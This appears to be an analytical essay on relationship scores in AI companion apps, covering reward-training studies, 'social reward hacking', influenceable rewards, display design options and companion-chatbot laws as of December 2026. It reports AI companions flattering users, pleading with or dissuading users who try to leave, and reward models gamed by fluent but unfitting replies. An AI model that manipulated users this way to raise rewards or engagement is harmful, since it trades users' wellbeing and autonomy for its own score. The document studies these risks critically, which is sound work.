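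The Qwen model was prompted to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Training raised its average score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with similar simulated users. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood (below 10) fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The model's score on a maths test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, and its score on a coding test rose slightly.

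The model began to praise users and show empathy more often. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice now improved the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned when advice would be welcome. This is the kind of improvement a relationship reward should produce, and it would help users who get a list of tips from a chatbot when they want sympathy.

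The main weakness is that DeepSeek-V3 played the user by default in both training and testing, so the model may have learned partly what pleases DeepSeek-V3. It still did fairly well, scoring 59.6, with a stricter and more reserved simulated user, but that was only a different set-up of the simulation. The experiment involved no real people, so it did not test whether someone having a bad day would still think the next morning that the praise was deserved.

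In *Echo-N1*, a project at the company NatureSelect, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) also trained a companion model on related rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human. The model earned the empathy reward only if its reply beat a reference answer of middling quality. The researchers found that a reward model for humanlike style could be gamed if it saw replies without the conversation, because it then favoured text that sounded human but didn't fit what the user had said. They also noted that a reply one user finds natural may feel too forward to another, which is a problem for any score that gives every user the same points for warmth.

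Neither project used a displayed score, but replacing their rewards with one would be a small change. For example, the simulated users in EIBench already update a number for their relationship with the model, and a developer could use that number as a reward rather than as a test result.

### When a relationship reward helps

Rewarding a model for improving relationships can make it better at other things. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model in role-played social situations, such as negotiating or working together, where two characters have private goals. GPT-4o rated how much each remark helped with a character's goal, with the relationship between the two, and with learning something new. The researchers compared training on single ratings with training on the average of all three.

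On a set of 14 difficult situations, the model trained only on the goal rating scored 7.21 out of 10 for achieving its goals. The model trained only on the relationship rating scored 7.24 for goals, so rewarding rapport taught negotiation just as well. The model trained on the average of the three ratings scored highest, at 7.81. Yu and colleagues suggest that the ratings capture different parts of a good conversation, and that combining them makes it harder for training to exploit errors in any one of them.

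These scores came from GPT-4o, which had also supplied the ratings for training. When people judged the conversations, the combined reward scored 5.89 and the goal reward 5.80, a gap of 0.09 compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings. The combined reward also scored higher with five other models as judges and five as partners, so the researchers reject reward hacking as an explanation. That seems right, since people didn't rate the result as worse, but most of the extra gain from adding relationships and learning appeared only when a model was the judge.

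The case for relationship rewards is reasonable but limited. A cold or tactless model is a worse assistant, and a reward that only counts correct answers won't teach it tact. In the invented example, training on the score helped users as long as it was mainly replacing curt replies. The risk is lower if the relationship is only one part of the reward and something else measures whether the user got good advice, as in Sotopia-RL and in Meta's version with the lower weight on hearts.

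Sotopia-RL also rewarded the relationship as a means to a goal that its judges could check separately. A companion app may have no goal beyond making the user feel close to the character. In that case, the company will have no second measurement to show when training has gone too far, unless it tracks something like the user's sleep, mood or friendships.

### Social reward hacking and influenceable rewards

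If a model's reward depends on a person, the model can earn more reward by changing that person. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls one form of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and relational cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, in a way that earns it short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. The rewards could be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings.

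Their examples include excessive flattery and emotional appeals that keep a user from ending the relationship, such as a Replika character dissuading someone from deleting the app. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no attacker to guard against. A relationship score would fit the definition if, for instance, a character learned to seem jealous because jealous remarks led users to send reassuring messages worth 8 points each.

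The paper presents an argument without experimental evidence, and the definition is hard to apply. A question about a user's childhood may fit the definition, or it may help someone who has nobody else to tell. Distinguishing the two would require measuring how the question affects the user's wellbeing over time, which companies rarely do.

It may not even be clear which of the user's wishes should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change how a person evaluates those actions. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates it at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further one at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him if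 the interaction lasts more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

Using only Bob's original wishes avoids this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him conspiracies and never let him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose wishes count, including these. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

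Suppose a woman asks her AI companion in January to encourage her to see her friends. At first she likes it when the companion suggests going out. But it also tells her how much it enjoys their evenings together, and by spring she would rather stay in and dislikes the reminders. A model trained on her spring reactions will stop reminding her, while one trained on her January reactions will keep reminding her even if she dropped those friends for good reasons.

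Unlike Bob's ratings, a score with fixed rules gives the model no way to change how many points a compliment earns. But the model can still change how willing the user is to give compliments and whether she thinks the points are worth having.

### When the user wants the number to rise too

In most examples of reward hacking, the model does something that the person whose goal the reward represents doesn't want. Kirk and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to make more mess to clean up. Its owner would object as soon as they saw the broken vases. But a user of a companion AI who can see the score may be trying as hard as the model to raise it, and may be delighted when it goes up.

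This removes user complaints as a useful check on over-optimisation. ChatGPT's most vocal users began complaining about the April update almost at once, which helped OpenAI notice the problem. But someone who has spent three weeks trying to reach level 5 has little reason to report that the character has become too easy to please. A company that relied on complaints to detect over-optimisation might receive more of them after fixing the problem than before.

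Something like this happened with GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting against OpenAI's plan to retire the model that February, partly because its replacement seemed cold. OpenAI said 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which could be about 100,000 people. They knew the criticisms of the model and still wanted it. This doesn't prove that they were harmed or that they wanted it for its flattery, since GPT-4o may have suited them in other ways.

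Whether it counts as hacking depends on what the reward was for. If an adult wants an affectionate character and training on the score produces one, the reward has arguably worked as intended. The vase comparison fits better when the user wanted company or practice at conversation and the score led both user and character towards something else. It also fits if the user came to want the result only because the character had spent months encouraging it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of optimising for warmth and continued engagement, so companies should answer for it whether or not they intended it. On that view, they would be responsible even when the user welcomes the attachment.

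Users who try to raise the score also make it a worse training signal. When someone pastes in a script of flirtatious lines to gain points, the character's previous reply gets credit for a rise it didn't cause. If users did this at random, the errors would mostly cancel out over millions of conversations, but some replies probably prompt it more than others. When a character hints that it would love a compliment, the user thinks of the points and gives one, and training then makes such hints more common. The user and the model could end up reinforcing each other's shallow affection without any intent to deceive.

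A company could test whether users' efforts to raise the score affect the model by training two copies of it, one on scores from users who can see them and one on scores from users who can't. If the copy trained on visible scores produced more requests for compliments than the other copy, those efforts would have changed the model as well as the users' own messages.

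## Should the score be shown, hidden or removed?

If an app changes a character as a closeness score rises, the best reason to show the score is that users can see why the character is changing. Suppose a character has been polite for three weeks and then starts calling a user "darling". A user who can see the score knows that he has just passed a threshold. If the score is hidden, he may think that something he said moved her, or that she had been hiding her feelings.

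A visible score also helps people other than the user. Rauh and colleagues could record relationship levels in three apps because the apps displayed them. If they had tested an app like Suzune, which hides its five ratings, they would have seen that a character was growing warmer but not why. Parents, journalists and regulators would have the same problem with a hidden score.

But users learn much less from a total than from the rules behind it. Seeing 43 out of 100 doesn't tell them which messages earn the most points or what will change at the next threshold. Grok's users could see their level and still relied on guides that contradicted one another. The number does give users a target, however, which can lead to gaming and pressure.

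Hiding the score leaves users without a number to raise, but it also lets the company influence them without their knowledge. The character could become colder towards people who stop paying, or save her warmest messages for those who have been visiting less, and users would notice only her mood. Suzune's developer hides the scores for a harmless reason, to keep conversations genuine, but users can't tell that app from a manipulative one.

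An app could avoid much of this dilemma by publishing the rule without showing a running total. A settings page could explain that the character becomes more informal after about forty conversations, and that she discusses sex only if the user has allowed it. Users would then know why she changes, but wouldn't have a progress bar to fill. Some would still exploit the rule, but they wouldn't know how close they were to the next stage. This works less well when a language model awards the points, because the company can publish the criteria but can't say exactly what a message will earn.

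### Adults who want to play

Many adults enjoy romance games and understand how the meters work, and some companion users add a score themselves. If they know a program calculates the number and like raising it anyway, removing it takes away something they enjoy to protect other people.

Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. In Xin's account, American laws mostly respect users' choices about how far a relationship with an AI should go and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and regulate the relationship itself.

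The main objection is that some users may not be choosing freely. Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, in an essay quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), ask whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when, for many, "the alternative is nothing at all". This is a serious worry about companions in general, but it doesn't justify treating every lonely adult as incapable of choosing. It is a better argument against making the companionship depend on the score, because someone with few other people to talk to will find it hard to refuse the game if refusing makes the character colder.

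An adult has more clearly chosen to play if the score is off by default, the app explains what earns points, and the user can turn the score off later without losing the character's warmth or memory. A user who signed up for conversation and then found a score bar on the screen has not chosen a romance game in the same sense.

### Snapchat's ranking of friends

Snapchat has tried a similar ranking with human friends. Its paid version included a "solar system" in which a friend was the sun and the subscriber was one of eight planets, from Mercury for the friend's closest contact on the app to Neptune for the eighth closest. In April 2024, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the rankings were making teenagers anxious, Snap switched the feature off by default but still let subscribers turn it on.

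Snap hid the ranking rather than removing it, and the app still tracked who was close to whom. This protected people who had never asked to see their position and kept the feature available to those who wanted it. It is unclear whether teenagers became less anxious.

A low relationship score with an AI character should hurt less than a low rank in Snapchat's planets in one respect, because it doesn't mean the character prefers other people. But Snapchat's planets at least reflected how much two real people communicated. A companion app could show the same affectionate character with a score of 20 or 80, depending only on the rule its developer chose.

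### Which part of the loop to change

Companies can do more than show or hide the score. Messages are turned into points, and points lead to rewards or changes in the character. Each option below interrupts a different part of this process.

| Option | What it interrupts | What remains | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The target and any rewards tied to it | Pressure from what the character says | Yes, Nomi |
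| A score without unlocks | The reward for passing a threshold | The wish to fill the bar | In experiments, and by users who have a chatbot display an affection level |
| A cap on daily gains | Points for very long sessions | A reason to return tomorrow | Possibly, in an earlier version of Replika |
| No loss for absence | The penalty for missing a day | A reason to earn more | Partly, through Duolingo's streak freeze |
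| A score the model can't read | The score's direct effect on replies | Users' efforts to raise it | Unclear, because companies rarely publish their prompts |
| A scorer kept out of training | Training the model directly to raise the score | Training on hearts, ratings or return visits | Possibly common, but outsiders can't check |
| A description in words | The exact distance to the next level | An explanation of what has changed | In games; only a proposal for companion apps |

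Removing the score is the simplest option, and Nomi's popularity suggests that a company can do without one. But removing it doesn't remove other kinds of pressure. Nomi's character, for example, pleaded with a departing user. Removing a score after years of use would also upset people who were proud of their level. The company could stop awarding points but let them keep a record of the level they had reached.

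Taking away the unlocks would probably help less than it seems, since levels that unlocked nothing still led people to tag more images. But users would no longer have to earn affection, and those who ignored the bar would miss nothing. Alternatively, a company could keep outfits as rewards but stop tying warmth or sexual content to the score.

A daily cap prevents long sessions, but it also gives users a reason to keep coming back. With a cap of 10 points a day, nobody using the invented app could reach its 100-point unlock before the tenth day, even though sending the ten empty messages needed each day takes only 30 seconds. Rauh and colleagues describe a known dark pattern called "playing by appointment", in which a product gets people to return on its schedule, and found some form of it in all five apps they audited.

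A weekly cap of 70 points would put less pressure on users to return every day. Someone who talks to the character only on Saturdays could reach 100 on the second Saturday instead of the tenth under the daily cap. The app would need to explain the limit. The Replika reviewer who disliked seeing awards shrink may have reached an unexplained cap of this kind.

Not penalising absence is easier to defend, because a user gains little from the threat of losing a streak. Duolingo's streak freeze softens the penalty only for users who buy one. An app could make missed days harmless for everyone by showing the total number of days the user has visited, which never falls.

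If the app keeps the score out of the prompt, the model can't respond to it. But if the character behaves the same way at every level, there is less reason to show the score, because it doesn't reflect anything about her. A user may still read a rise from 40 to 60 as growing affection, so the app should make clear that the number only tracks activity.

Keeping the scorer out of training is worthwhile, but a model trained on hearts or return visits may still learn the same habits. Users also can't verify that the scorer was kept out. Rauh and colleagues found that the privacy policies they read were unclear about whether the companies could train models on users' conversations.

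Describing the relationship in words could preserve most of the score's explanation while giving users much less of a target. Instead of showing "level 12", the app might say that the character now remembers the user's job and speaks less formally. Labels such as "acquaintance", "friend" and "soulmate" would still be levels that users could try to raise.

Nobody has compared these options in a companion app. For an app that keeps a score, the most promising design is probably to hide the score by default, avoid locking affection behind score thresholds, avoid penalizing users for being away, and explain plainly anything that changes the character. Users who want a game would still have one, but nobody would have to play it to be treated warmly.

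### The law in December 2026

No law discussed here mentions relationship levels or streaks. The closest is Oregon's rule on reward systems for minors, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Does it reach points, levels or streaks? | Whom it protects | How authorities or users enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026 | Not by name, but bans on inducing dependence might apply | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Warnings, orders to correct or stop the service, and fines |
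| California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026 | No | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Lawsuits by injured people |
| Oregon's SB 1546, in force from 1 January 2027 | Probably, if their purpose is to reinforce behaviour or prolong use | Minors, under the rule on rewards | Lawsuits by injured people |
| Washington's HB 2225, in force from 1 January 2027 | Not by name, but some reminders and purchases might count | Minors, under the rule on manipulation | The state's Consumer Protection Act, including private lawsuits |
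| The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | Consumers | Not yet settled |

#### China

China's rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), doesn't mention points, levels or streaks. Article 10 forbids providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Article 8 bans excessive catering to users that makes them dependent and damages their real relationships.

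A regulator could use these articles against the affection points on an app like XingYe, but would have to connect the points to dependence. The company could reply that the points are only meant to be fun. The rule on leaving the service may be easier to apply to a streak. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not use further interaction to obstruct them. A character who answers "goodbye" with a warning about a 90-day streak would arguably break this rule.

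The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, with or without a score. A character presented as a study partner might still have levels, but children under 14 would need a guardian's consent, and guardians must be able to limit spending. Adults get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If the provider finds signs of excessive dependence, they also get a prominent notice that they are talking to an AI.

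Providers have to monitor users to find those signs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that an earlier draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their level of dependence. The final rules could therefore lead companies to keep another hidden measure of the relationship to decide when to intervene. A relationship score would be a poor measure for this purpose, even if a convenient one, since a high score may only mean that someone has used the app for a long time.

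The rules also require providers to get a user's separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from conversations, which would limit some uses of a scorer in training. Providers must also file a safety assessment when they launch a service or add a related function, and a new relationship score might count as such a function.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports ordinary fines of about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 when a violation harms someone's life or health. These are small sums for a large company, so the power to stop a service matters more. The law firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

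China had reasons for its rules beyond evidence of psychological harm. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites reports that the government also worries about falling birth rates and wants people to find human partners. An adult who doesn't share that aim could reasonably object to protections meant to serve it.

#### California

California nearly regulated the rewards themselves. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the March 2025 version of SB 243 required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging more engagement or use. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause, comparing such rewards to techniques that other digital products use to keep people coming back.

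The clause would have applied more easily to some scores than to others. When a language model awards 3 points one day and 6 the next, the number of messages needed to reach a level varies, but it stays fixed with a counter that awards 1 point per message. A streak is also predictable, though the wider ban on encouraging use might have covered it. A rule against unpredictability alone would therefore have pushed companies towards simple counters, which are the easiest scorers to game.

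The ban was dropped from the bill. It was still there in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), but the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), which analyses the version of 4 September, does not list it among the main provisions. The public analyses don't explain why. The Senate committee had warned that the clause, along with the bill's required disclosures, raised free-speech questions, and industry groups opposed the bill. When the Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support over the September amendments, the loss of the reward ban was not among its four main complaints.

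The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as passed, mainly requires disclosures and a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts chatbots in video games, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or sex. Adding levels to a companion app would not qualify it for the exemption.

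The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a follow-up bill that concerned sexual content for minors and did not restore the ban on rewards. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing a stricter bill in 2025. He feared that the stricter bill might end up banning minors from using conversational AI at all, when they need to learn to use it safely. That objection is weaker against a rule on scores, since a teenager can learn to use a chatbot without a streak.

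#### Oregon and Washington

Oregon has passed the kind of clause that California dropped, but only for minors. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent an AI companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise their time with it. The clause applies whether or not the rewards come on a variable schedule, so it could cover predictable levels and daily streaks. The bill as introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546*, was stricter because it prohibited companies from causing a companion to give minors such rewards.

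A company could still plausibly argue in its defence that its levels are meant to show progress rather than prolong use, which would make internal documents important evidence. It could also argue that the app awards the points, not the companion. That defence looks weak when the score changes how the character behaves, and weaker still when the model playing the character awards the points.

According to PolicyRisk's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026), users who suffer a real loss or injury can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger. A court can also order the company to stop the violations.

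Washington's law lists examples of manipulation. The version the state House passed, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), gives eight that apply to minors, including excessive praise meant to create attachment, romantic bonds, and statements suggesting the minor needs to return often. A message from the character that the streak ends at midnight might count, but it is less clear whether a silent counter on the screen would. Because these are only examples, a court could also find that a level system is manipulative.

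IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the law also covers purchases the companion presents as necessary to maintain the relationship. Charging a teenager to restore a broken streak with a character comes close to this. A button like Soul's, which speeds up the relationship for a fee, fits that description less well because the user isn't paying to keep what they already have.

These protections depend on knowing who is a minor. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, considers Oregon's test the broadest, because it applies when a company has reason to believe that a user is under 18. Washington's applies when the company knows that a user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed at minors, and California's applies only when the company knows. The difference could matter a good deal, since app-store ratings made 2,589 of 4,346 companion apps accessible to minors in a count that Rijo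 cites.

A law that named scores and streaks would be easier to enforce than one about "excessive praise". The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that such rules should be clear, testable and based on concrete product features. A visible streak fits that description because an inspector can open the app and look for it. But if the law banned only visible scores, a company could hide the number and keep using it, so the law would also have to cover what the score unlocks and how it changes the character.

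#### The European Union

The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is the most likely route to a European rule on scores. The Commission has consulted the public on dark patterns and addictive design, both of which could include streaks and levels, but the Act isn't yet law. Rauh and colleagues want legislators to use the Act to update the EU's lists of unfair terms and practices so that they cover generative AI services, including companions. They add that existing consumer law could deal with some of the manipulative ways the apps make money.

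The EU's AI Act bans certain purposefully manipulative techniques, and Rauh and colleagues ask whether the ban covers the dark patterns in companion apps. The ban applies only if a technique causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for a relationship level alone.

They also recommend classifying AI services that are likely to form relationships with users as "high-risk" under the AI Act. Companies would have to assess the effects of such services before release, have people oversee them and report serious incidents afterwards. App stores would need their own checks on consumer safety. China already requires app stores to check whether a companion service has completed its safety assessment.

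None of these recommendations is specifically about relationship levels. A required assessment could still be useful, because a company, unlike outside auditors, can randomly show the score to some new users and not others. It could then compare how often the two groups return, how much they spend, how they feel after a month and how easily they leave.
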